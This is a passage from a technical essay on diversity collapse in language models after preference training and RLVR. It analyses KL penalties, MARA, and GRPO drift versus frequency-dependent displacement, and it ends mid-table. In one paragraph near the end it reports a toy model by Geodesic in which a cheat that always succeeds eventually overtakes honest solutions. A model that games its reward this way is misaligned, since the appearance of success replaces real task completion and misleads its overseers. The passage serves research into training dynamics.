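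The outputs lost much more variety in meaning than in wording. The effective number of types, computed from embeddings, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while the variety of word sequences stayed level or rose. In Think's stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 as embedding spread fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge still preferred the later stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

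One of the steepest losses was on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions of value, where Think's embedding spread fell by 78%. This measure can't show which views disappeared. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, accuracy dropped on hard problems but the answers were no more varied.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by comparing the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. When they looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following formatting instructions and 57% to 64% remained in mathematics. On programming problems, 38% remained in one set and less than 10% in another, where nearly all the lost variety consisted of mistakes.

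When a model loses correct alternatives, sampling several answers to the same problem improves its accuracy less. Two Olmo models each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but one had twice as much variety among its correct answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the more varied model's accuracy by 15% and the other's by 7%.

d'Aliberti and colleagues removed errors from the measurement altogether. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with several correct solutions, and a program checks both whether an answer is right and which solution it is. One type of problem asks for a colouring of a network in which no two connected points share a colour. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three RLVR algorithms in five problem domains. Variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the Python domain, the model at first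 solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After one of the algorithms, it did so for only 22.

Seven frontier models each averaged fewer than 1.5 effective solutions on problems with as many as 355 solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 1,024 answers to 128 of the harder colouring problems and got every one right, but two answers to the same problem matched 95.1% of the time. The test can't show which stage of training made these models so repetitive, because there were no earlier versions to compare them with. The small Qwen experiment did compare results before and after training, but it links the loss of variety to RLVR on checkable answers, so it isn't evidence about training on human preferences.

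### Models compared with people

A model's variety can also be compared with that of a human population, rather than that of a base model. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tested pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one with preference training and one without, on tasks that people had already done. In one task, each person twice chose the colour they associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Answers from two people will differ more than one person's two answers if people have different ideas of the colour of obligation, but only about as much if everybody has the same vague idea.

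The researchers simulated a population by varying the prompt or the randomness of sampling. On their measure of the difference between individuals, people scored 15.82. Every model, with or without preference training, scored lower, and preference training was associated with a further drop of about 0.5. A second task was to judge which animals or politicians resemble each other. In this task, preference training lowered by 0.079 the estimated probability that a population held more than one concept of the same thing. For people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The Gemma models were an exception in some settings.

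In the colour task, the drop linked to preference training was only about 3% of the human score. Most of the preferences used in that training came from AI systems. Only one of the five pairs, Llama and Llama-Chat, differed by training on human preferences, and Murthy and colleagues had to leave out the Llama base model because it gave too many invalid answers.

Models can also be more varied than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the chance that two of a model's responses match by the chance that two human responses match. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is over-dispersed. If 90% of people choose coffee and 10% choose tea, two people match 82% of the time. Two responses from a model that chooses each drink half the time match 50% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.61.

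On three large opinion surveys, three of the four instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was close to 1. The comparison on programming problems used the structural similarity of programs instead of exact matches. By that measure, two Gemma models were less varied than human programmers and two Qwen models were more varied, though one of those Qwen models, Qwen3.5-4B, was less varied than the human respondents on the surveys.

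After taking these measurements, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned each model on human answers. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on every survey, and on code they moved toward it from above and below. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. The model that began close to 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it recovered.

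Their explanation splits the expected gap into three parts. Let p_i be the human share of answer i, q_i the model's share after one round of fine-tuning, and b_i the average error in that share over many repetitions with fresh data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i q_i^2\Big] - \sum_i p_i^2 = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(q_i) + \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_i p_i b_i$$

The first two terms are never negative, so random and systematic errors both tend to reduce variety. For example, if people divide evenly between coffee and tea, models trained on small data sets might favor coffee 60 to 40 as often as they favor tea 60 to 40. The errors cancel on average across models, but two answers from the same model match 52% of the time instead of 50%. Ecologists call such chance changes drift.

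Over-dispersion is possible because the third term can be negative. If a population divides 90 to 10 and the model has learned only a 70 to 30 split, two of the model's answers match 58% of the time, compared with 82% for two people's answers. In experiments with small models that started from random parameters, over-dispersion appeared when there was very little data. With more data, the models were mostly too uniform.

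### What competition for reward cannot explain

Losses of variety are common, and preference training often adds to them. The stage that removes the most variety differs between model lineages, and the size of the loss depends on the task and the measure. Competition for reward therefore shouldn't be taken to explain every loss, and the loss from supervised fine-tuning is the clearest exception.

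Supervised fine-tuning has no reward for responses to compete over, and the invasion test gives the opposite result for it. (This calculation is an inference, not a result from the studies above.) Imitation maximizes

$$J(p) = \sum_i d_i \log p_i$$

where d_i is type i's share of the training data. A type's fitness is then d_i/p_i. Average fitness is 1, so each type grows at the rate

$$\frac{d_i}{p_i} - 1$$

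Under imitation, a type's growth rate is positive whenever the type is rarer in the model's answers than in the training data. If 40% of the training answers recommend tea and the model recommends it 1% of the time, tea's growth rate is 40/1 − 1 = 39. If none of the training answers recommend tea, its growth rate is −1 however common it is in the model's answers. Imitation therefore keeps every type that appears in the data and removes those that don't.

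When supervised fine-tuning causes a large loss of variety, the data is therefore the first likely cause to consider. Think's two teachers may have given it little variety to imitate. They had already been through further training, so competition for reward could have narrowed their answers before Think was trained on them. The raters of text-davinci-002's training samples could have had a similar effect by approving only the kinds of answer they liked. Small samples add the errors that Skobelev and colleagues describe, which occur even without any reward.

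The similarity of responses across different prompts also needs another explanation, because those responses don't compete directly. Competition for reward more plausibly explains why RLHF reduced the variety of summaries of the same post, and why DPO reduced variety in the Instruct lineage. It explains the loss of correct solutions in ModeBench less easily, because those solutions all earned the same reward.

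## Why small reward differences drive out alternatives

When two responses earn different rewards, training on reward alone eliminates the lower-scoring one, however small the difference. A KL penalty prevents complete elimination, but at the strengths developers often choose, it can leave the lower-scoring response too unlikely to appear in practice.

### Growth without a penalty

In the replicator equation, type i grows at the rate r_i − r̄ per unit of its own probability, which is also the rate of change of log p_i. Subtracting the same expression for type j cancels the average reward:

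$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = r_i - r_j$$

If the rewards are fixed, the log-ratio changes at a constant rate, so the ratio itself grows exponentially:

$$\frac{p_i(t)}{p_j(t)} = \frac{p_i(0)}{p_j(0)}\; e^{(r_i - r_j)\,t}$$

In the drinks example, coffee's reward is 0.41 higher than tea's. From an even split, coffee reaches 99% of the probability after about 11 units of time (the learning rate determines how long a unit is). If people preferred coffee by only 51 to 49, the gap would be 0.04 and coffee would take about 115 units to reach the same share.

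This equation is older than most work on diversity collapse. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connected it to policies that turn raw scores into probabilities, as language models do. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derived it for a continuous-time version of PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse follows from the expected-reward objective itself, not from poor exploration. They describe the divergence as exponential, but their theorem is about ordinary gradient steps on the logits, which follow a different equation:

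$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r) - p_j\,(r_j - \bar r)$$

With only two drinks, the right-hand side equals 2p_i p_j(r_i − r_j), so once coffee dominates, its odds over tea grow roughly in proportion to time rather than exponentially. Tea's probability still approaches zero, but more slowly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes the ordinary gradient as a "warped" version of the replicator equation and proves that it also concentrates probability on the highest-reward options.

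Ecologists call this outcome competitive exclusion. David Tilman's R* rule predicts that when species compete for one resource, the species with the lowest R* wins, even if its advantage is slight. A species' R* is the level of the resource at which its population neither grows nor shrinks. Suppose alga A has an R* of 2 units of phosphate and alga B has an R* of 2.1. If A has the water to itself, it uses up phosphate until only 2 units are left, which is too little for B to survive. If B arrives first, it leaves 2.1 units, which is enough for A to spread and replace B.

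In training, average reward has the role of phosphate, but the direction is reversed. As coffee becomes more common, the average rises toward coffee's reward, which is higher than tea's. The type that can persist at the highest average reward wins.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

If q_i is type i's probability under the reference model, the KL penalty changes type i's fitness to

$$F_i = r_i - \beta \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

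apart from a constant, −β, that is the same for every type. The policy stops changing when all types have the same fitness. Setting F_i equal to a constant and solving for p_i gives the best policy:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{Z}\, q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. It cancels when we compare two types:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \log\frac{q_i}{q_j} + \frac{r_i - r_j}{\beta}$$

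These formulas hold for single responses, and for types if all responses within a type earn the same reward. Researchers knew the optimum long before the current work on diversity, and DPO is built on it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used the log-ratio formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to examine whether the best policy is varied.

Consider two responses that are equally probable under the reference model, with rewards that differ by 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better response 52.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy favours it by e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. At β = 0.01, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, it is e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³ to 1. The ratio grows exponentially with the reward gap divided by β, so a small β magnifies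 small differences in reward. The same happens if developers replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, because the reward gap is still divided by the bonus's coefficient.

A higher probability under the reference model can offset a lower reward. In a simulation with 100 possible tokens, GX-Chen and colleagues gave one group of tokens a reward of 0.75 and another a reward of 1, but made the lower-scoring group more probable under the reference model. The log-probabilities were about −4.05 for the lower-scoring group and −5.95 for the higher-scoring one. The two groups should be equally probable when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The simulated policy did switch from favouring the lower-scoring group at β = 0.15 to favouring the higher-scoring group at β = 0.10. Lowering β therefore moves a policy from what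 the reference model favours toward what the reward favours, and the two groups are equally probable at only one value of β.

The formula describes the best policy, which training may not reach. It predicts that a strong enough penalty restores the reference model's variety. But when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty in their summarization experiment, the variety of outputs for a given prompt fell further, which the formula doesn't readily explain.

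### Positive probability is not the same as variety

Some researchers cite the same optimum as proof that the penalty prevents collapse. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write flawed reasoning steps and another to detect them. They argue that the policy cannot collapse to a "deterministic or low-support distribution" because q_i e^(r_i/β) is positive whenever q_i is, so every response the reference model might give keeps some probability. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image generation, also credits the penalty with mitigating collapse, using β = 0.01 for new images and 0.02 for edits.

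The two sides agree on the mathematics but define collapse differently. Juneja and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the policy gives every response a positive probability. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as varied only if it gives all high-reward responses a high probability. Juneja and colleagues also note that the policy concentrates on the best responses as the coefficient approaches zero.

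Under their own settings, the two definitions can be far apart. The model that writes flawed steps earns a reward of 1 for an error that escapes detection and 0 for one that doesn't. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus each have a coefficient of 0.01, and the formula for the optimal policy divides rewards by their sum, 0.02. If the reference model finds two errors equally probable, but one escapes detection 60% of the time and the other 50%, the best policy makes the first error about 150 times as often as the second. If the first escapes 90% of the time instead, the ratio is about 500 million, although both errors still have a positive probability.

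In ecological terms, the KL penalty is real self-limitation. Fitness now contains the term −β log(p_i/q_i), which falls as a type becomes more common and rises without limit as it becomes rarer. If tea is rare, coffee is dominant and the reference model favours neither, tea's growth rate is approximately

$$r_{\text{tea}} - r_{\text{coffee}} + \beta \log\frac{p_{\text{coffee}}}{p_{\text{tea}}}$$

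The last term eventually exceeds any gap in reward, so every type with nonzero probability under the reference model passes the invasion test. The KL penalty is a stabilizing mechanism that works however small its coefficient is, unlike the earlier penalty of c·p_i.

But a type can pass the invasion test even if it grows only when it is extremely rare. If the gap is again 0.1 and β = 0.1, tea's growth rate is about 0.36 when the policy recommends it 1% of the time, so tea recovers quickly. At β = 0.001, its growth rate is −0.095 at the same share and still −0.086 at one in a million. It becomes positive only when tea's share falls below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

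If tea's equilibrium share is about 10⁻⁴⁴, a model that had answered a billion times a second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have recommended it. Similarly, when an ecological equation predicts a stable population of much less than one plant, the species will in practice be absent. In training, tea becomes too rare to sample reliably at much larger shares than 10⁻⁴⁴. At β = 0.01, its equilibrium share is about 1 in 22,000, so only about one in 1,400 groups of 16 sampled responses contains it. In the other groups, the penalty can't directly raise tea's probability, which is one reason the penalty may be slow to restore a rare type.

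### Reversing the direction of the KL

Many researchers attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, D_KL(π‖π_ref), is the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own responses. The forward KL, D_KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's responses and is large when the policy gives very low probability to responses that the reference model often produces. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", so forward KL seems better suited to preserving variety.

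GX-Chen and colleagues object that this description applies to fitting a distribution that is too simple for its target. For example, when fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL spreads it over both. But if every option has its own adjustable probability, minimizing either divergence reproduces both peaks.

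Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a language model usually can't represent the ideal policy exactly, and that reverse KL then causes further collapse. In one of his examples, three of five responses are correct, and the ideal policy keeps the reference model's proportions among those three. He compares two imperfect policies: one stays close to the ideal proportions and is correct 93% of the time, while the other is correct 98% of the time but gives a single response 88% of its probability. By his figures, the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.06. A gain of 0.05 in average reward is then enough to outweigh the loss of most of the variety among the correct answers.

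The textbook description also doesn't carry over directly because the KL here is a penalty on distance from the reference model, not a measure of distance from the ideal policy. With a forward KL penalty, a type's fitness becomes

$$F_i = r_i + \beta\,\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The second term is the fitness from supervised fine-tuning, d_i/p_i, with the reference model in place of the training data and β as a weight. A forward penalty therefore adds a dose of imitation to the pursuit of reward. Setting every F_i equal to a constant Λ gives the optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues derive:

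$$p_i = \frac{\beta\, q_i}{\Lambda - r_i}$$

Λ is the value above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. The table gives the results of both formulas for two responses that are equally probable under the reference model and whose rewards differ by 0.1.

| β | Share of the lower-scoring response, reverse KL | Share of the lower-scoring response, forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
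| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.0045% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴²% | 0.5% |

Both directions of the KL penalty concentrate the policy as β shrinks. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove this for reasoning strategies in RLVR, treating each strategy's reward as fixed. Under forward KL, all strategies except the best have a combined share of at most β(1 − q)/Δ, where q is the best strategy's share under the reference model and Δ is its lead in reward over the runner-up. They find that the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric compromise between the two directions, also concentrates the policy when the reward gap is large enough relative to β.

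At small β, the lower-scoring response's share shrinks in proportion to β under forward KL but exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues understate this difference when they conclude that the direction of the KL penalty matters less than its strength, the rewards and the reference probabilities. With a share of 0.5%, the lower-scoring response would have a 78% chance of never appearing in 50 answers, even though people prefer it almost half the time.

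A more thorough change would use forward KL to fit the policy to the ideal distribution, instead of only penalizing its distance from the reference model. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from the ideal distribution, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that nobody can draw those samples efficiently. Filtering a model's answers and training on the good ones approximates this. According to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), forward KL fitting keeps more of the original variety but loses some precision. If the target is the optimum for a small β, even a perfect fit reproduces a collapsed distribution.

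Experiments with forward KL have given mixed results, nearly all of them in RLVR. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and database queries. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon terms improved both first-attempt accuracy and pass@k over GRPO. The model's solutions had a single style with reverse KL and several with forward KL. But the method also changed which prompts the penalty applied to. Before training, they separated the prompts that the model had already mastered from the rest. They removed the penalty from the harder prompts. On the mastered prompts, they trained the model to keep reproducing stored answers it had generated before training. The benefit may come from this rehearsal as much as from the direction of the KL.

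*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the opposite ranking for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reverse KL did better in mathematics, probably because forward KL kept more entropy than was useful. *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to remove, weaken or reverse the penalty and finds that they can improve pass@k but often destabilize training or reduce first-attempt accuracy.

### Changing the rewards instead

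GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), follows from the log-ratio formula. Two responses are equally probable in the best policy if the rarer one's extra reward exactly makes up for its lower reference probability. MARA gives every good response the reward that achieves this:

1. Sample a batch of responses and score them as usual.
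2. Choose a threshold τ that separates good responses from the rest.
3. Among the good responses, pick the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
4. Replace the reward of each good response y with

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)$$

5. Leave the other rewards alone and continue the ordinary update.

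Suppose the reference model recommends coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, each in a single fixed wording. Their rewards are 1 and 0.9, β is 0.1, and the threshold is 0.8. Without MARA, the best policy recommends coffee 9 × e¹, or about 24, times as often as tea. With MARA, coffee is the anchor and its reward stays at 1. Tea's reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.22, and the best policy recommends each drink half the time.

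MARA is easy to add to existing training because it needs no separate measure of how different two responses are. However, it equalizes the probabilities of individual responses rather than types of response. If one drink had a single acceptable wording and another had a hundred, the first would get about 1% of the probability. MARA also helps only responses whose rewards reach a threshold. For chat, GX-Chen and colleagues set this threshold at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards, so it could exclude a minority's favourite with a modest average score.

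They first tested MARA by asking a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to choose 1 or 2 at random and giving a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. In all but one run of ordinary training with a KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model favoured. Many MARA runs produced a nearly even mix, and format accuracy was similar.

Their chat experiment is closer to preference training. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on user requests, using a reward model to score its responses. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar algorithm in which each response's reward is compared with the average reward of the others. For evaluation, they used a different reward model to score ten responses to each new prompt.

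| Training | Reward on new prompts | Distinct kinds of response | Embedding spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The forward KL version of MARA did best on reward and on distinct kinds of response. The reverse KL version's lead in distinct kinds is smaller than the standard errors of about 0.25. Neither version restored the embedding spread that the model had before training, and the reverse KL version had the lowest spread of all. These results suggest a modest gain in variety.

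The gains in chemistry were modest too. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an algorithm that trains a model to propose drug-like molecules, and allowed each method 10,000 reward evaluations. In the main comparisons, REINVENT with MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-reward molecules than REINVENT alone, but broader measures of structural variety were about the same or slightly lower. With a different value for one REINVENT parameter, REINVENT alone found more high-reward molecules in three of four comparisons.

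Substituting MARA's reward into the fitness formula shows which kind of mechanism it is. For every good response,

$$F_y = r(z) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \beta \log \pi(y)$$

The response's own reward and reference probability have both dropped out. Good responses now differ in fitness only because some are more common than others, so MARA is an equalizing mechanism. The term that helps rare responses, −β log π(y), comes from the KL penalty, which was there already. (Inverse probability scaling, the remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose, instead makes the reward itself depend on how common a response is.)

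MARA's stability therefore depends on the penalty. At any positive β, the best policy divides probability evenly among the good responses, but the pull toward that even split is proportional to β, so it disappears at β = 0. If tea has fallen to 1% and coffee has the rest, tea's growth rate is about 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.0046 at β = 0.001.

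## Why equally good responses disappear too

A checker gives two correct solutions to the same problem the same score, so neither can displace the other by scoring higher. Correct solutions still disappear, as they did for the small model in the ModeBench experiments. The objective doesn't require this loss. Without a KL penalty, every mixture of correct solutions has the same expected reward. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy keeps equally rewarded solutions in the same proportions as the reference model. The cause is more likely to be how training changes the policy.

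Two groups of researchers have analysed that movement for GRPO. One concluded that equally good solutions disappear by chance, and the other that the most common solution displaces the rest because it is already common.

### Drift among equals

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar start from the replicator equation. GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage, so all correct responses grow at the same rate and the ratio between any two of them stays constant:

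$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = 0$$

Suppose that 60% of a model's correct answers to a problem use algebra and 40% use a drawing. The average update raises the probability of both kinds by the same factor, so the split remains 60 to 40. A split of 90 to 10 would also persist. This is neutral stability, which means that nothing pushes the shares away from their current values or brings them back after a disturbance.

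Disturbances are inevitable because training estimates each update from a limited number of sampled responses. The Wright-Fisher model is the standard description of such chance changes in population genetics. Suppose a meadow has room for exactly 20 plants, and each plant in a new generation descends from a randomly chosen plant in the old one. If there are 12 daisies and 8 buttercups, the next generation has 12 daisies on average, but 10 or 14 would not be unusual. Each generation starts from the previous generation's numbers, so the changes accumulate. Eventually one species fills the meadow, which geneticists call fixation. The daisies' chance of reaching fixation equals their current share, 60%. The chance that two randomly drawn plants belong to different species falls by an average of one part in 20 per generation, so a meadow of 200 plants would lose its variety ten times as slowly.

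Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add noise of this kind to their equation, treating the training batch as the population. They assume the form of the noise instead of deriving it from GRPO's updates, and it matches those updates imperfectly. When every response in a group is correct, GRPO makes no update, so that group causes no drift, but the noise in their equation continues.

They also ran a simulation with 12 possible solutions, eight of them correct and belonging to three strategies. They counted a run as fixed once a single solution had at least 75% of the probability and one strategy had at least 90%. With batches of 16, the median run took about 4,700 steps to become fixed. With batches of 64, no run did so within 5,000 steps. This is consistent with drift, which should be slower in larger batches. But the replicator update they give for GRPO assigns every correct solution a fitness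 of exactly 1 and contains no sampled quantity. Taken literally, it would never change the ratios between correct solutions, and they don't explain how noise entered the simulation.

### When being common is an advantage

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model the same algorithm and find a systematic force where the first analysis finds none. If s_i is type i's share of the correct answers, their equation for its average change is

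$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = k\, s_i\Big(s_i - \sum_j s_j^2\Big)$$

where k is a positive rate factor that is the same for all correct types. For shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum of squares is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Algebra's share changes by 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.52) = +0.048 and the drawing's by 0.4 × (0.4 − 0.52) = −0.048, each times k. The gap widens although both methods are always right.

The equation is a replicator equation. Each type's fitness is its own share, which ecologists call positive frequency dependence, and the average fitness is the sum of squares. The sum of squares never falls, so the correct answers never become less concentrated. *G2RPO* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order of the shares never changes and that the type with the largest share at the start ends up with everything, unless there is an exact tie for largest.

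The invasion test gives a different result for each analysis. In the neutral account, a rare drawing in a population of algebra grows exactly as fast as the algebra does, so its invasion growth rate is zero, and the same is true with the methods reversed. In the account by Rad and colleagues, a rare type has a share near zero and the established type a share near one, which makes the rare type's growth rate

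$$k\,(0 - 1) = -k$$

This holds for every type, so whichever one is established keeps out all the others. An even mixture is unstable, because the slightest lead for one type starts to grow.

Daisies and buttercups can be in the same position. If each species holds back the other more than itself, say with effects of 1.2 on the other and 1 on itself, both invasion growth rates are −0.2b. Whichever species had a head start then wins, which ecologists call a priority effect. Which species fills a meadow therefore depends on the meadow's history as well as the two plants' traits.

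The rate factor k limits how far the process goes. With a perfect checker it equals η√(w(1 − w)), where η is the learning rate and w the probability of a wrong answer. It is greatest when half the answers are wrong, falls to about a fifth of that when 1% are wrong, and approaches zero as wrong answers disappear. Rad and colleagues also give an equation for w, and together the two equations give the concentration at any level of accuracy. (The following figures are calculated from their equations and do not appear in the papers.) Suppose half the answers are wrong at first and algebra accounts for 60% of the correct ones. By the time 99% of answers are correct, algebra's share of them has risen to about 83% if all the wrong answers were of one type. If the wrong answers were scattered over very many types, its share is almost 99%, because scattered errors take longer to remove and the imbalance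 has more time to grow.

### Two ways to measure a step

The analyses disagree because they assume different geometries. Suppose a policy uses algebra with probability 0.6 and a drawing with probability 0.4, and ten sampled answers, all correct, split six to four. Ordinary gradient training gives the policy one push per answer, so algebra gets six pushes to the drawing's four and gains. The natural gradient, which underlies the replicator equation, divides each push by the probability of the answer. Algebra then gets 6/0.6 = 10 and the drawing 4/0.4 = 10, so the ratio stays the same. If chance had produced a split of seven to three instead, the natural gradient would give 11.7 and 7.5. The natural gradient is neutral on average, but chance variation in the samples still shifts the ratio, which causes drift.

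The same point follows from the equation for ordinary gradient steps on the logits, once the two rewards are set to a common value r:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (p_i - p_j)\,(r - \bar r)$$

As long as some wrong answers remain, r is above the average reward and the more common type pulls ahead. Rad and colleagues put the contrast in terms of a matrix, the softmax Jacobian, which converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. GRPO multiplies the advantages by this matrix twice. A step that maximizes reward minus the KL divergence from the policy just before the step multiplies them by it only once, and that gives the plain replicator equation. (This is not the usual penalty on distance from the reference model.)

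The ordinary gradient better describes GRPO as developers use it, because the algorithm doesn't divide a response's push by its probability. It is still an idealization, because the equations give each type of answer to each prompt its own logit, whereas a language model has no separate logit for "algebra". The optimizers used in training also rescale the gradients.

Drift remains under the ordinary gradient. *Rate or Fate?* also includes Wright-Fisher noise, which shrinks as groups get larger. A response with a clear lead should still win nearly every time, but luck largely decides close contests. Among n correct answers, a lead of d in share produces an expected surplus of nd answers, with random variation of about √n, so the lead begins to outweigh the noise after about 1/d² correct answers. For a 60 to 40 split, that is 25 answers, or roughly three groups of 16 if half are correct. For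 a 51 to 49 split, it is 2,500.

A toy model from the research group Geodesic shows both kinds of behaviour. It has three actions, two with the same high reward and one with a lower reward. With exact gradients, the high-reward action that started more probable always came to dominate. Geodesic then started the two high-reward actions at equal probability and estimated each gradient from a finite sample. Different runs ended with very different mixtures, and the outcomes varied more when the samples were smaller and the steps larger. Once one action gained a lead by chance, later updates increased it.

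This feedback can even favour a worse response for a while. That matters for human preferences, because two answers seldom earn exactly the same reward. Suppose an early policy suggests tea 30% of the time and coffee 10%, and rambles the other 60%. Let rambling earn 0, tea 2 and coffee 2.41, so the average reward is 0.84. Tea's logit grows in proportion to 0.3 × (2 − 0.84) = 0.35 and coffee's to 0.1 × (2.41 − 0.84) = 0.16, so tea increases its lead although people prefer coffee. Geodesic's version compares honest solutions to a task, which succeed 80% of the time, with a cheat that always succeeds. A policy that started with little cheating learned the honest solution first. With enough further training the cheat took over, which always happens eventually in this model when the gradients are exact.

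### Predictions for STaR and DPO

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's main diagnostic result, the Diversity Decay Theorem, describes how the probabilities of correct solutions change under three algorithms. Under GRPO they drift randomly, under STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner) one solution takes all the probability, and under DPO they become equal.

STaR samples solutions from a model, keeps those that reach the right answer and fine-tunes the model on them. According to the theorem, the log-ratio of two correct solutions then grows at the rate s_i − s_j. Rad and colleagues find the same rate for GRPO, apart from the factor k.

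Judging from the formulas given earlier, the contrast between STaR and GRPO seems to come from the analysis rather than the algorithms. The theorem's formula for STaR has the frequency dependence of an ordinary gradient, while its formula for GRPO comes from the natural gradient. STaR imitates its own correct answers, and under the natural gradient an imitated type grows at the rate d_i/p_i − 1, where d_i is its share of the training data. If the policy is right with probability a, a correct solution's share of the data is p_i/a. Every correct solution then grows at the same rate, 1/a − 1, however common it is, so STaR is as neutral as GRPO. With ordinary gradient steps on the logits, the log-ratio of two correct solutions grows at (1 − a)(s_i − s_j) under both algorithms, and the most common correct solution displaces the others.

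The prediction for DPO runs the other way. DPO's loss pushes hardest on a preferred response while the policy's implied reward for it is still low. The theorem turns this into a fitness that falls as a preferred response becomes more probable:

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\log p_i - \ell_0)\big)$$

with ℓ₀ a constant. Rare preferred responses then grow faster than common ones, so each can invade, and they settle at equal probabilities. If this were right, DPO would contain a stabilizing mechanism for everything people like. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar still count the outcome as a form of decay, because equal probability for every wording does nothing for a strategy that has few wordings. They add that noise may let a subset of the solutions dominate anyway.

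Two features of actual DPO weaken the prediction. The formula compares every response's probability with the same constant, but DPO compares it with that response's probability under the reference model. The force therefore equalizes p_i/q_i, the ratio of each response's probability to its reference probability, rather than the probabilities themselves. If the reference model recommends coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, and people like them equally, DPO's best policy also recommends them 90 to 10. The theorem also treats each response as always preferred or always rejected, but people often compare coffee with tea, and DPO lowers the probability of whichever loses.

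Measurements don't support the claim that DPO makes equally good responses equally probable. In the Olmo 3 models, DPO reduced embedding spread in both the Instruct and the Think lineage. This doesn't directly refute the claim, because embedding spread covers all responses and would also fall if DPO spread probability evenly over preferred responses that resembled one another. But the paper's supporting evidence is the 12-solution simulation, whose main rule for DPO equalizes by construction, since it sets a correct solution's fitness to minus the logarithm of its sampled share. A second version trained on pairs and allowed ties, which also favor equal probabilities.

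### What GRPO did to correct solutions

Of these papers, *G2RPO* measures GRPO's loss of variety most directly, by comparing GRPO with a variant that gives a bonus for rare correct solutions. Rad and colleagues trained two models on DAPO-17K, a set of math problems, for eight passes through the data. They sampled 16 responses per problem, scored each by whether its final answer exactly matched the correct one, and switched off the KL penalty.

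To count types, they converted each response into an embedding and used the DBSCAN algorithm to group embeddings that lay close together. Each group of correct responses counted as one type. The table shows the results for ordinary GRPO, along with accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students.

| | Qwen3-14B-Base, before | After GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before | After GRPO |
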